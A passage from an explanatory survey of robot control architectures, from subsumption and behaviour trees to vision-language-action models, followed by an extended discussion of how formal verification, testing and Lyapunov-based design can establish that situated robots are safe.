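People had trouble getting purely behaviour-based robots to do a different task. Herbert, for example, had no input for a request such as "bring two cups instead".

Long tasks also need memory, because many steps leave no visible trace like the can in Herbert's hand. A robot that has to salt the soup once can't tell by looking whether it has already done so.

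Tuning was also difficult, because the designer had to find out which modules interfered with each other. Twelve modules form 66 pairs that might interfere, and Herbert's 40 form 780, though most pairs never interact. Moore reports the criticism that subsumption was difficult to scale up to more complex robots, and Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, makes a similar complaint about behaviour-based robotics in general. Gat thought that subsumption lacked good ways to manage complexity.

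### Planner, sequencer and skills

Several groups arrived at much the same remedy around 1990, a controller with three layers that run at different speeds. Yang classes two of the best known, ATLANTIS and 3T, as hybrid architectures. Gat, who designed ATLANTIS, explained the division by what each layer has to remember:

- **Skills** connect sensors to motors in a fast loop and keep little or no record of the past.
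- **The sequencer** remembers what has happened so far, switches skills on and off, and responds when one fails.
- **The planner** searches through possible futures. It may take seconds or minutes, so it runs separately and never holds up the skills.

Gat expected skills to fail sometimes, and he wanted them to detect their failures so that the sequencer could try something else.

Many robots now use a behaviour tree as the sequencer. Games programmers developed the method to control characters. The program runs through the tree from the top several times a second, and each part returns success, failure or "still running". Suppose someone tells a robot, "Bring me the blue mug from the kitchen." The planner looks up the mug's last known position and a route, and fills in this tree:

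- Use the first of these that works:
  - Check that the user has the mug.
  - Do all of these in order:
    - Check that the robot is holding the mug. If not, drive until it is within reach and grasp it.
    - Check that the robot is beside the user. If not, drive there.
    - Hand over the mug.

| Moment | User has mug? | Robot holding it? | Mug within reach? | Skill that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
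| Setting out | No | No | No | Drive to mug |
| At the kitchen counter | No | No | Yes | Grasp |
| Mug in hand | No | Yes | Not checked | Drive to user |
| Mug falls in the corridor | No | No | Yes | Grasp |
| Beside the user | No | Yes | Not checked | Hand over |
| User takes the mug | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | None |

The program checks the conditions again on every pass, so a robot that drops the mug goes back to grasping without a special rule for that case. But the designer has to choose the right conditions. Without the check at the top, the robot would hand over the mug, detect that its hand was empty and take the mug back.

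Each layer handles a different kind of surprise. If a person steps into the corridor, the driving skill steers round them without involving the tree or the planner. If the kitchen door is locked, the driving skill returns a failure that the tree cannot handle. The planner then adds "door locked" to its facts and searches for another way into the kitchen.

Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren showed in 2017 that a behaviour tree can reproduce a subsumption controller. The tree lets an engineer read the priorities from the order of the branches instead of tracing them through the wiring.

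Such systems commonly ask a person for help as a last resort, but this can fail when too many robots ask at once. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a human to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked junctions.

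### Language models as planners

People still had to write the planner's facts and action descriptions. Large language models offered a way to avoid this because they had learned a great deal about everyday tasks from text. In SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google published in 2022, the robot had a library of learned skills, each with a short description. To choose the next skill, the program multiplied the language model's score for how well each one fitted the request by a learned estimate of its chance of working from where the robot was.

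Suppose a robot is asked to clean up a spilled drink and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, which multiply to 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.4, so the robot looks for a sponge. On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84 per cent and carried it out for 74 per cent.

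Hoffmann and Patni describe how researchers then added models that turned camera images into sentences, so that the planner could update its description and plan again. Researchers also added models that wrote short programs to move the robot. The links between these parts became the bottleneck, because a sentence such as "the mug is near the edge" leaves out the mug's exact position and how to grip it.

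### From images and words to motion

A vision-language-action model removes these links. It is a single system that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movement commands. It is usually based on a model trained on images and text from the internet. An early form generated movements much as a language model generates words. Hoffmann and Patni describe one that output seven numbers. Three set the gripper's position, three its orientation and one how far it was open. Each number could take 256 values, so if the gripper can travel a metre in some direction, one step is about 4 millimetres. Such models ran 3 to 10 times a second, which Hoffmann and Patni consider too slow for real tasks.

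Many newer systems use a large network to interpret the scene and a smaller one to produce smooth movement. The table gives figures for three of them. The result for Physical Intelligence's π0.6 comes from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), and the other figures come from the systems' developers.

| System | Architecture | Commands per second | A measured result |
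|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Large model in a data centre, small decoder on the robot | 50 | 79% average success on six long tasks, such as packing a lunch box, after extra training |
| Helix (Figure, 2025) | 7-billion-parameter model running 7 to 9 times a second, which guides an 80-million-parameter one | 200 | Turned parcels label-side down in about 4 seconds each, correctly about 95% of the time |
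| π0.6 (Physical Intelligence, 2025) | 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with a smaller network for movement | 50 | Ran without human help 92% of the time in a commercial laundry |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. At 92 per cent autonomy, the laundry robot would still need a person for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

The command rates can also mislead, because a robot may send several commands for each new set of images. Physical Intelligence's earlier π0 generated 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement, and its faster robots carried out 25 of them, or half a second's worth, before using new images. If a person's hand moved at half a metre a second, it could be 25 centimetres from where the last image had shown it. The Stanford Cart had the same problem with a delay of ten minutes. Physical Intelligence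 has since developed a way to compute the next movements while the robot is still carrying out the current ones.

General language models can now control robots directly too. OpenAI's Astra was not designed for the physical world, but Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that it can learn on its own to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and a camera.

### Long tasks and the return of the sequencer

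Long tasks are still difficult for robots. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that the most impressive demonstrations involve jobs that take a person a few minutes. Physical Intelligence's latest model could retain information for up to 15 minutes by compressing earlier observations into text. That text is a stored symbolic description of the world, though no programmer wrote it.

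Errors also add up over a long job. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, a job with 20 steps works only 36 per cent of the time. If a sequencer detects each failure and retries the step once, with the same chance of success, the whole job works 95 per cent of the time. This is a strong reason to keep a sequencer above even very good learned skills, although retrying doesn't help when a failure can't be undone, such as a broken egg.

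Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should concentrate on tasks that take five to ten minutes. He expected general AI companies to solve long-term planning. Understanding AI doubts that planning will separate so cleanly from the shorter tasks, since people often change a plan after learning something halfway through a step.

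### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A neuro-symbolic robot combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, propose a design in which a symbolic planner must approve every plan before the robot acts on it. Their example is fastening a small screw:

1. A vision model identifies the screw and reports its thread size as M3, with a confidence of 0.70.
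2. The product's design files give the hole's thread size as M3 and its material as aluminium.
3. The planner confirms that the two match, selects a Phillips screwdriver and looks up the maximum torque, 0.6 newton-metres.
4. It produces a plan: pick up the screw, align it, insert it, tighten it and check the torque.
5. During tightening, the controller aborts if the torque rises too steeply as the screw turns, a sign that the screw has gone in crooked.

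If screws keep going in crooked, the system can propose a lower torque limit, such as 0.55, which a human expert has to approve.

The approval in step 3 resembles the precondition checks in STRIPS and has the same weakness. If the camera has misread the screw, the plan passes the check but is still wrong. The confidence score helps because it lets the planner avoid relying on doubtful facts, and the torque check in step 5 may catch the remaining errors. The design therefore needs both fast low-level reactions and high-level logic. Wickramarachchi and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often it would work.

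### How much of Brooks's programme survives

Vision-language-action models connect sensing to action more directly than Shakey did, since they have no readable list of facts between camera and motor. Unlike Brooks's robots, they use one network for every task instead of dividing the controller by task. Developers add tasks by training the model further, which changes weights that older tasks share and can worsen performance on those tasks, whereas Brooks added layers without changing the lower ones. SayCan is closer to Brooks in this respect because its skills are separate, though it has a central planner.

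Whether the new models contain a central world model depends on the definition. They need not store an explicit map or a list of facts, but Hoffmann and Patni argue that the knowledge the models have learned from text, images and video amounts to a largely disembodied world model.

This is part of their case that "embodied AI" is only weakly embodied. They argue that in an embodied system, the body itself performs part of the task. For example, simple mechanical legs can walk down a gentle slope with no motor or controller. The robots they reviewed, from 2022 to 2024, made little use of this. Reducing every arm to seven numbers for the gripper leaves out the arm's joints and contact forces, and a single loop through one large network prevents fast reflexes from running alongside slow decisions.

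They also object to how the models learn, which they compare to a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. In each pair of kittens, one walked around an arena while its movements pulled the other along in a trolley. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked could later place their paws by sight and avoid a drop. Most robot training data comes from people steering robots by remote control, which puts the robot in a similar position to the kitten in the trolley. Hoffmann and Patni acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact, because the recordings can include the motor commands, which the passive kitten never had.

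The case against calling these models "weakly embodied" has grown since Hoffmann and Patni's review. Helix controls individual fingers, and its two networks run at different speeds. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a method for improving its models through reinforcement learning on real tasks, so the robot learns from the results of its own attempts. A shared "brain" for different bodies may not be a contradiction either. Hoffmann and Patni themselves point out that animal brains send fairly simple commands, which circuits in the spinal cord turn into movement. The label therefore fits the models of 2022 to 2024 better than the newest ones, though most still lack a good sense of touch.

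### Brooks on humanoid robots

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies such as Tesla and Figure were collecting the wrong data by filming people at work. His main objection was that video records none of what the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand detect. He cited a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took about four times as long.

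Brooks also thinks that the robots are learning the wrong thing. They learn which action to take in response to current sensor readings, while people often seem to follow a plan that they adjust by touch as they go. He suggests that a finite-state machine might represent such a plan. This resembles a sequencer over reactive skills and differs from the purely reactive control that people associate with him.

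Brooks admits he was surprised that language models learned to write without any experience of the world, which is the obvious objection to his argument. He replies that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all relied on carefully engineered ways of preparing the data, and that nobody has developed these for touch. This reply is now weaker for images, because since 2020 networks with much less built-in visual structure have matched the older designs when trained on enough pictures. The shortage of touch data is the stronger part of his reply.

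In the same month, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, which Brooks recommended to his readers. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of the tasks. Understanding AI reports that the robot succeeded 52 per cent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. Each task needed its own training. Turning a sock inside out required 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data.

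Brooks had written in reply to a reader that current approaches would not be able to learn the tasks at all, and that he was not arguing about speed. He was wrong about at least some of Holson's tasks. The company's published π models take camera images and joint positions as input, with no touch sensors in the fingers. But a 52 per cent success rate is too low to be useful in a kitchen, and Brooks's formal prediction is about robots in actual use: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036."

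Some developers are now collecting the kind of data he asked for. Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans* describes a glove from Genesis AI that records pressure as well as movement. The company says its robot hands can make an omelette in 20 steps. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* says some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

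Commercial use is still narrow. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that more than 60 per cent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, although the manufacturer said newer ones were twice as fast. Its makers had to retrain it for every new product. In January 2026 Holson set a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any task on the list.

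## What verification has to establish about a situated system

Robots now sort laundry and move boxes where people work, so someone has to decide whether they are safe enough. One approach is to prove that the program is correct. Harper argued that such a proof, however good, cannot show that an intelligent machine is safe, and complained as part of that argument that formal methods deal only with verification.

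### Correct programs and correct behaviour

The argument has four steps:

1. A formal method proves that one description of a system matches another, for example that a program matches its specification.
2. The method has to take some statements as true without proof, including the first statement of what the system should do.
3. Intelligence and safety are properties of a machine's behaviour in its environment.
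4. A proof that the program matches its specification therefore does not establish that the machine is intelligent or safe.

As Harper put it, developers learn from formal methods "how to define a system, not what system to define". They can use a formal method to build a program that meets a specification, but not to find out whether the specified behaviour is satisfactory. Mike Ellims made a similar point in the e-mail debate among safety engineers when he said that embedded software creates a hazard only when it interacts with the outside world.

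Harper called knowledge of how to express a problem and refine it into a working system "design science", and theories that explain and predict what happens in the real world "natural science". For a robot that has to brake, natural science covers friction and how people walk, while design science covers methods for checking that the code computes the braking distance correctly. Harper thought safety researchers had concentrated on design science. One paper, on specifying a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, had about 20 pages on the specification language and about 5 on modelling collision avoidance, though Harper admitted that counting pages was crude.

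The two kinds of knowledge also differ in how certain they can be. A proof that a particular version of a program matches its specification holds permanently. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Harper argued that a theory about behaviour in the real world can survive tests but never be proved, because the next test might refute it. Harper still thought such theories useful, since airliners fly on control laws based on Newton's mechanics, which relativity has superseded. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands absolute proof, but physicists know quite precisely where Newton's mechanics stops being accurate, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a robot will behave in a busy café. Harper left open how many tests a theory of behaviour should survive before engineers rely on it.

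### One program, four situations

Suppose a robot travels at 1 metre per second and detects obstacles up to 0.8 metres ahead. It takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1 m/s². It covers 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 0.5 metres while braking, so it stops after 0.7 metres, with 10 centimetres to spare.

In general, a robot with speed v, delay t and braking b needs a gap of

D = vt + v²/2b + V(t + v/b)

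where V is the speed of anything coming towards it. The last term is the distance that a person, say, covers while the robot is stopping. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derive this distance with additional terms for a robot that speeds up during the delay.

| Situation | Gap needed at 1 m/s | Highest safe speed with a range of 0.8 m |
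|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, still obstacle | 0.7 m | about 1.08 m/s |
| Slippery floor (braking of 0.6 m/s²), still obstacle | 1.03 m | about 0.87 m/s |
| Dry floor, person approaching at 1 m/s | 1.9 m | about 0.42 m/s |
| Slippery floor, person approaching at 1 m/s | 2.9 m | about 0.29 m/s |

On the slippery floor, the robot hits a wall at about half a metre per second. On the dry floor, it collides with the approaching person about 0.4 seconds after detecting them, while still moving at nearly 0.8 metres per second. The code is identical in all four situations, and a proof that it applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds of detecting an obstacle would be correct in all of them.

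The figures for an approaching person also depend on what "safe" means. They assume what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, which requires the robot to stop before any contact, though the person may still walk into it. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the person enough room to stop. If the person takes half a second to react and then slows down at 2 m/s², the gap needed on the dry floor grows by 0.75 metres, from 1.9 to 2.65 metres. A theorem prover can be used to check either property, but not to decide which one is needed in a hospital corridor.

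### Putting the environment into the proof

The first step of Harper's argument is too narrow. Since the 1990s, researchers have also verified hybrid models, which combine a program's decisions with equations for physical motion. Mitsch and colleagues did this for ground robots. Their proofs hold for any positive braking power, any limit on the delay and any path an obstacle might take, provided its speed does not exceed a known maximum. The same proofs therefore cover the slippery floor if b has the right value, and Mitsch and colleagues suggest using the braking power available on the current terrain.

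Mitsch and colleagues also mention earlier work that closely fits Harper's description. Other researchers had proved that a C program correctly implemented a standard method of obstacle avoidance, which allows only speeds from which the robot can stop in time. But they had argued informally, without proof, about how the method would affect the robot's motion. Mitsch and colleagues proved the part about motion, so the two results together cover much more of the safety argument than either does alone.

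The model of the environment still has to be right. As Mitsch and colleagues write, formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". If an engineer enters a braking power of 1 m/s² and the floor allows only 0.6, the proof remains valid but the robot still hits the wall. They describe how to turn the proofs into checks that the robot runs while it moves. These could detect weak braking, but if they first detect it during an emergency stop, it may be too late to avoid a collision.

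Harper's conclusion therefore needs a small amendment. Formal methods can prove things about behaviour in an environment, but only if someone has described that environment, and engineers have to check the description by observation.

### Safety and liveness

The required property concerns the whole of a machine's motion over time. Harper and Winfield represent behaviour as a trajectory, the path that the machine's state follows from moment to moment. For the stopping robot, the state has to include the position of any person nearby. They distinguish two properties:

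- **Safety:** the trajectory never enters a state known to be hazardous.
- **Liveness:** the trajectory eventually reaches the goal.

One collision refutes a claim of safety, but no finite recording can refute a claim of liveness that has no deadline, because the robot might still arrive later.

Neither property implies the other. A robot may reach its goal but hit people on the way. It may also be safe but not live, like a robot that never moves or the corridor robot that turned left and right forever between two boards.

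The two properties can also conflict. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers the stopping robot's detection range during its 0.2-second delay. If people might run anywhere in the building, the only way the robot can guarantee that it will be stationary at any contact is never to move. Mitsch and colleagues say that liveness is usually much harder to prove than safety, because an obstacle could keep moving into the robot's way. To prove that a robot can get through an intersection, they assume that the other vehicle never stops, so the proof doesn't cover one that parks there. Even then, the proof shows only that the robot has some way through. They needed further proofs, with deadlines, to show that it would always make the right choices.

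A precisely stated liveness property may still fail to capture what the designers want. In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues specify a group of robots that use radio contact to stay together. A robot that loses contact turns round. One property they wanted was that, from some moment on, every robot would always be in range of at least k others. They noticed that the robots could satisfy this property even after splitting into separate groups of k + 1. With k = 2, twelve robots could split into four groups of three with no contact between them, and the program would still provably meet its specification.

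A proof of safety also covers only the hazards that engineers have identified. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini describe safety as "not doing the wrong thing" and point out that engineers first have to identify every wrong thing the system might do.

### The full claim

For a situated machine, the claim to verify is that in every environment that meets the stated assumptions, the closed loop of controller, machine and environment has the required property. In symbols:

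For every environment E, if A(E) holds, then the loop C + M + E has property P.

C is the controller, M the machine and A the assumptions. For the stopping robot, P might be that it never touches an obstacle. A would then have to include at least these conditions:

- The floor always allows braking of at least 1 m/s².
- The sensor can detect every obstacle within 0.8 metres.
- No obstacle moves.

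A glass door might violate the second condition on a perfectly dry floor.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which is a property established for a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of the real machine in the place where it works. If the model has the property and the assumptions hold for that model, machine and place, the real machine has the property too. If an assumption fails, the machine may still have the property, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

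They require that observation could refute an assumption. This excludes "the environment behaves reasonably", because nobody could say what would count against it. They also require that some environment could satisfy the assumption. Otherwise the claim that depends on it would be true of every machine, including one with no brakes, because the condition would never be met.

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Authors often described their assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely, and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. This is worrying when a robot depends on cameras and large neural networks. The survey left out research on interaction with people, so it doesn't show how well researchers state their assumptions about human behaviour.

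### What changes for a symbolic planner

Many of a symbolic planner's assumptions are already written down as facts and action descriptions, but reading them does not show whether they are true. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes software that turns an instruction into a plan that can be formally checked. A robot that has understood the instruction may still go to the wrong place if its plan is based on an out-of-date description of the scene. The software therefore predicts how each plan will change the world, reconciles the prediction with what the robot observes, and uses the result to interpret the next instruction. It passed all 98 tests in one suite, but tests of the software can't guarantee that a camera will detect every change in a room.

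*Algebraic World Model* (2026) shows unusually clearly the difference between checking a system's reasoning and checking its rules against reality. A program explores puzzle-like environments, learns their rules and proves consequences of those rules with the proof checker Lean. If a proved prediction is false, the learned rules must be wrong, because Lean has already checked the reasoning. The program can then explore further to correct them. This worked in environments where actions are discrete and their effects are immediately visible. In a warehouse robot, an error in a rule about friction might go undetected until the robot has to brake hard.

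A reactive robot depends on similar assumptions, but they are not written down. The follow-wall module in the corridor example, for instance, relied on nearby things on the right being walls. The planner's assumptions are easier to find, though an engineer who reads its list of facts may still not notice what is missing.

### Three billion hours

Testing a real robot avoids the need for a model, because the floor and the people are real. The difficulty is that dangerous failures may be very rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than r, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

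T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Aviation authorities have used a target probability of one in a billion per flying hour for each catastrophic system failure. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years for one machine running continuously. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would need 34 years. If one failure occurred during testing, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

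Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), citing a 1991 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, write in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that practical test programmes usually fall several orders of magnitude short of the reliability that regulators require.

Testing can support more modest claims. A claim of one failure in a million hours needs 3 million hours of testing, which 1,000 robots could collect in about four months. But this calculation assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use, so even 3 billion hours on dry floors would be very weak evidence about wet ones.

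Engineers can justify fewer hours of testing if they already have good reason to expect a low failure rate, perhaps from a proof. Their claim about the failure rate then relies heavily on that earlier evidence and its assumptions about the environment.

### Simulators that are too kind

Simulation is faster and safer than physical testing. But if a simulated floor always allows braking of 1 m/s², the stopping robot will pass a million tests in front of a wall without revealing what happens on a slippery floor. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that this makes rare events especially hard to assess. If an event never occurs in a simulation, testers cannot tell whether it is truly rare or whether the simulator cannot produce it.

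Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate a video of what should happen when a robot carries out a series of actions. *MiraBench* (2026) tests them for "optimism bias". It takes actions that succeed in reality and alters them enough that they should fail. For example, a gripper might close five centimetres to one side of a mug. If the video still shows the mug rising, the simulator is too optimistic. A bias of 0 means that the simulator predicts the failures, and 1 means that it always predicts success. A robot tested in a simulator with a high bias would look more reliable than it is.

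It is sensible to validate a simulator of this kind before trusting its results, as the title of the paper *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) advises. But engineers have to validate it against real tests, which cover only the conditions someone thought to try.

### Counting situations instead of hours

In 2015, Rob Alexander and two colleagues at the University of York proposed a different measure of testing, called situation coverage, which is how many of the relevant kinds of situation the tests have included. For the stopping robot, a tester might list three floor surfaces, four kinds of obstacle (a wall, or a person standing, walking or running), three levels of light and two loads. That makes 72 combinations, of which a month of driving an empty robot towards walls on a dry, well-lit floor covers one.

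The measure makes gaps visible, but it has limits:

- It depends on the list. If nobody includes floor surface as a factor, the tests can reach full coverage without a single slippery floor.
- One success does not show that the robot is safe throughout a category. On the dry floor, someone walking at 1 metre per second requires a gap of 1.9 metres, but someone walking at 1.5 requires 2.5.
- The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors with five values each give 9,765,625.

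Testers therefore have to choose which situations to try first. *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026) ranks them by risk for drones in mines, so that engineers test the most critical ones early. *SCALOFT* (2025) also applies situation coverage to a drone in a mine, and *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses a grid of situations for a ground vehicle. Ranking by risk makes good use of limited time, but it relies on existing risk estimates, which are likely to be least accurate for hazards nobody expected.

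### The same problem in embodied AI

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on discussions at an AI conference. It calls for test coverage to count objects, spatial relations and movements instead of neurons. Neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network the tests activate, is only weakly related to how many defects the tests find.

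They also explain why the specification is hard to write. "Do not harm humans" is often too vague to formalise, while a property of individual pixels is precise but has no obvious connection to harm. They suggest verifying an intermediate description, such as a list of the objects in a scene and the relations between them. This would make a proof easier to understand but bring back the problem of the world model, because the list might leave out the glass door. Zheng and colleagues accept that testing and verification give only partial guarantees "under bounded assumptions", which may fail once the robot is in use.

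*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) presents a way to turn safety requirements into statements that verification tools can check. The paper assumes that the requirements and design models are valid, and lists this assumption among the threats to its results. To reduce this risk, the case studies mainly use examples that other researchers had already validated. A team building a new kind of robot might have no such examples.

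*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) partly answers the question of how much testing is enough. In its method, engineers first verify a model of a camera-guided system in one environment. They then record new runs in the environment where they want to use the system, and calculate how confident they can be that the model still describes its behaviour there. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and representative of the new environment. If the floor by the entrance is slippery only when it rains, a week of recordings in dry weather could give high confidence in a model that is wrong about how the system behaves on wet days.

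## Proving that layered behaviours reach their goals and avoid hazards

In the preamble to a 1999 reprint of his 1986 paper on layered control, Brooks admitted that there had so far been "no decent mathematical analysis" of its ideas. Harper and Winfield tried to supply one in 2006. They wanted a way to prove in advance that each behaviour module would reach its goal, and would still do so when the modules shared motors. They compared seven behaviour-based designs and chose Connell's colony architecture, largely because an engineer can trace a wrong motor command back to the module that issued it.

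### A distance that grows before it shrinks

An ordinary Lyapunov function V must never rise. This is too strict for a machine with momentum if V measures the distance to the goal. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from its charging dock and rolling away at 1 metre per second. The docking module can command only a force, which changes the robot's acceleration, so the robot will get further away before it comes back.

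Harper and Winfield's second-order stability theorem allows V to rise for a while, on two conditions. V must start by rising no faster than a known rate, r. While V is rising, that rate must fall by at least a fixed amount, d, every second. V then never exceeds

Vmax = V₀ + r²/2d

where V₀ is its starting value. With V₀ = 1, r = 2 and d = 4, the proof is short:

1. After t seconds, V is rising at a rate of at most 2 − 4t.
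2. Integrating this rate shows that V is at most 1 + 2t − 2t².
3. This limit peaks when 2 − 4t = 0, which is after half a second, and its value there is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The added 0.5 has the same form as a braking distance, v²/2b, with V in place of position.

The docking robot fits these numbers if V is the square of its distance x from the dock and its motor can brake at 3 m/s². At the start, V′ = 2xv = 2 and V″ = 2v² − 2x × 3 = −4. V″ becomes more negative as the robot slows down, so the minimum deceleration of V is 4. The theorem guarantees that V stays below 1.5, so the robot stays within 1.22 metres of the dock. It turns back at 1.17 metres.

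The theorem's bound on how far the robot strays is sound, but its claim that the robot settles exactly on the goal needs a more careful argument. Ten centimetres from the dock, the same motor can give V a deceleration of at most 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the deceleration cannot stay above a fixed minimum of 4 all the way to the dock.

A control engineer might avoid the problem by including the robot's speed in V, so that V falls even while the robot is moving away. But as *Building a Better B-Dot* (2024) points out, there is no general method for finding a V that always falls. That paper, about stopping satellites from tumbling, uses theorems by Ahmadi and Parrilo that require V to fall only on average. V might go from 1 up to 1.3, for example, as long as the next step brings it down to 0.6. *Can We Prove Stability by Using a Positive Definite Function* (2009) also proves stability with a V that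 sometimes rises, and treats Lyapunov's original method as a special case.

### Direct Lyapunov Design

Engineers usually start with a controller and look for a V that proves it stable. Harper and Winfield start with V and look for a controller. The result is a table, which they call a motor schema, with one command for each small region of states. Their procedure, Direct Lyapunov Design, has six steps:

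1. Obtain a model of how the machine moves and responds to its actuators.
2. Choose the goal state and the region around it in which the module has to work.
3. Lay a grid of points over the region.
4. At each point, find the command that makes V″ most negative. Record the highest rate of rise and the weakest deceleration on the grid.
5. Build the table by applying each point's command to the whole cell around it.
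6. Use the formula for Vmax backwards to find where the machine may start. If V is 1.5 at the edge of the region, and r and d are 2 and 4 as before, the machine must start where V is at most 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

Steps 3 and 4 check stability only at the grid points. Harper and Winfield acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof, though they expect the result to carry over when the machine's motion varies smoothly. The result can fail close to the goal. Suppose a cell runs from 3 centimetres left of the dock to 7 centimetres right of it. Its centre is right of the dock, so its command is to push left. A robot 1 centimetre left of the dock is in the same cell, so the command pushes it away from the dock.

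An engineer could turn the grid check into a proof by also working out how much V″ can change within a cell. If V″ is −4 or lower at every grid point and cannot vary by more than 2 within a cell, it is at most −2 everywhere. But small cells make large tables. A module that reads six quantities, with ten values for each, needs a million entries.

### Leaving the motors to another module

The second-order theorem requires a particular deceleration only while V is not falling, so the module does not need to do anything while V is falling. For instance, if a wandering module is taking the robot towards its dock, the docking module does not need to issue commands until the robot stops getting closer.

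In a colony architecture, a module that always issues a command blocks every module below it. Connell had to choose by hand when each of Herbert's modules should be inactive, but in this method that rule follows from the goal and the choice of V.

The rule has side effects. If the docking module runs ten times a second, it may push the robot inwards for a tenth of a second before it detects that V is falling and stops. Without friction, the robot then coasts towards the dock at up to 0.3 metres per second and rolls past it, so the module has to act again. The robot ends up moving back and forth within about 5 centimetres of the dock. Because V measures only the distance to the goal, the docking module would also stay inactive while the wandering module took the robot towards the dock through a group of people.

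### Why less active modules get priority

A higher module interrupts the one below it each time it takes over the motors. Harper and Winfield reduce this interference with their Diminishing Activity Principle, which gives higher priority to modules that are active less of the time.

Suppose one module wants the motors for 75 per cent of an hour, or 45 minutes, and another wants them for 25 per cent, or 15 minutes. If the timing of the two is unrelated, they will both want the motors for 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 minutes. The overlap is the same whichever has priority, but the effect on the loser is not:

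| Module with priority | Module that loses time | Share of its active time lost |
|---|---|---|
| The 25% module | The 75% module | 11.25 of 45 minutes, or 25% |
| The 75% module | The 25% module | 11.25 of 15 minutes, or 75% |

The calculation holds only if the modules are active at unrelated times, and in a robot they often aren't. If both modules respond to people, the less active one might need the motors only when the other does. The ranking may also change with the surroundings. An obstacle-avoidance module might be active 5 per cent of the time in an empty corridor and 60 per cent in a crowd, where giving it low priority would be dangerous. The principle minimises interruptions but doesn't account for how much each one matters.

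### Protection modules

Some interference remains. Each table covers a limited region, and a higher module could drive the machine out of the region that engineers designed a lower one for. When the lower module regained control, the machine would be in a state that nobody had checked.

Harper and Winfield therefore distinguish achievement modules, which carry out tasks, from protection modules. A protection module has no goal of its own. It takes over when the machine leaves the region where its achievement module works, and otherwise issues no command. Higher layers have priority among achievement modules, but lower layers have priority among protection modules, so a new layer cannot override the protection of an older one.

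A machine with momentum will overshoot the edge of its safe region if the protection module waits until the machine gets there. In *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller*, Lal, McKinnis and colleagues (2021) calculate how far an aircraft can safely go before a backup takes over. A neural network normally flies the aircraft, and the backup is a conventional controller simple enough to analyse. Before passing on each of the network's commands, the switching program predicts the resulting state. If that state is outside the permitted zone, the program uses the backup's command instead.

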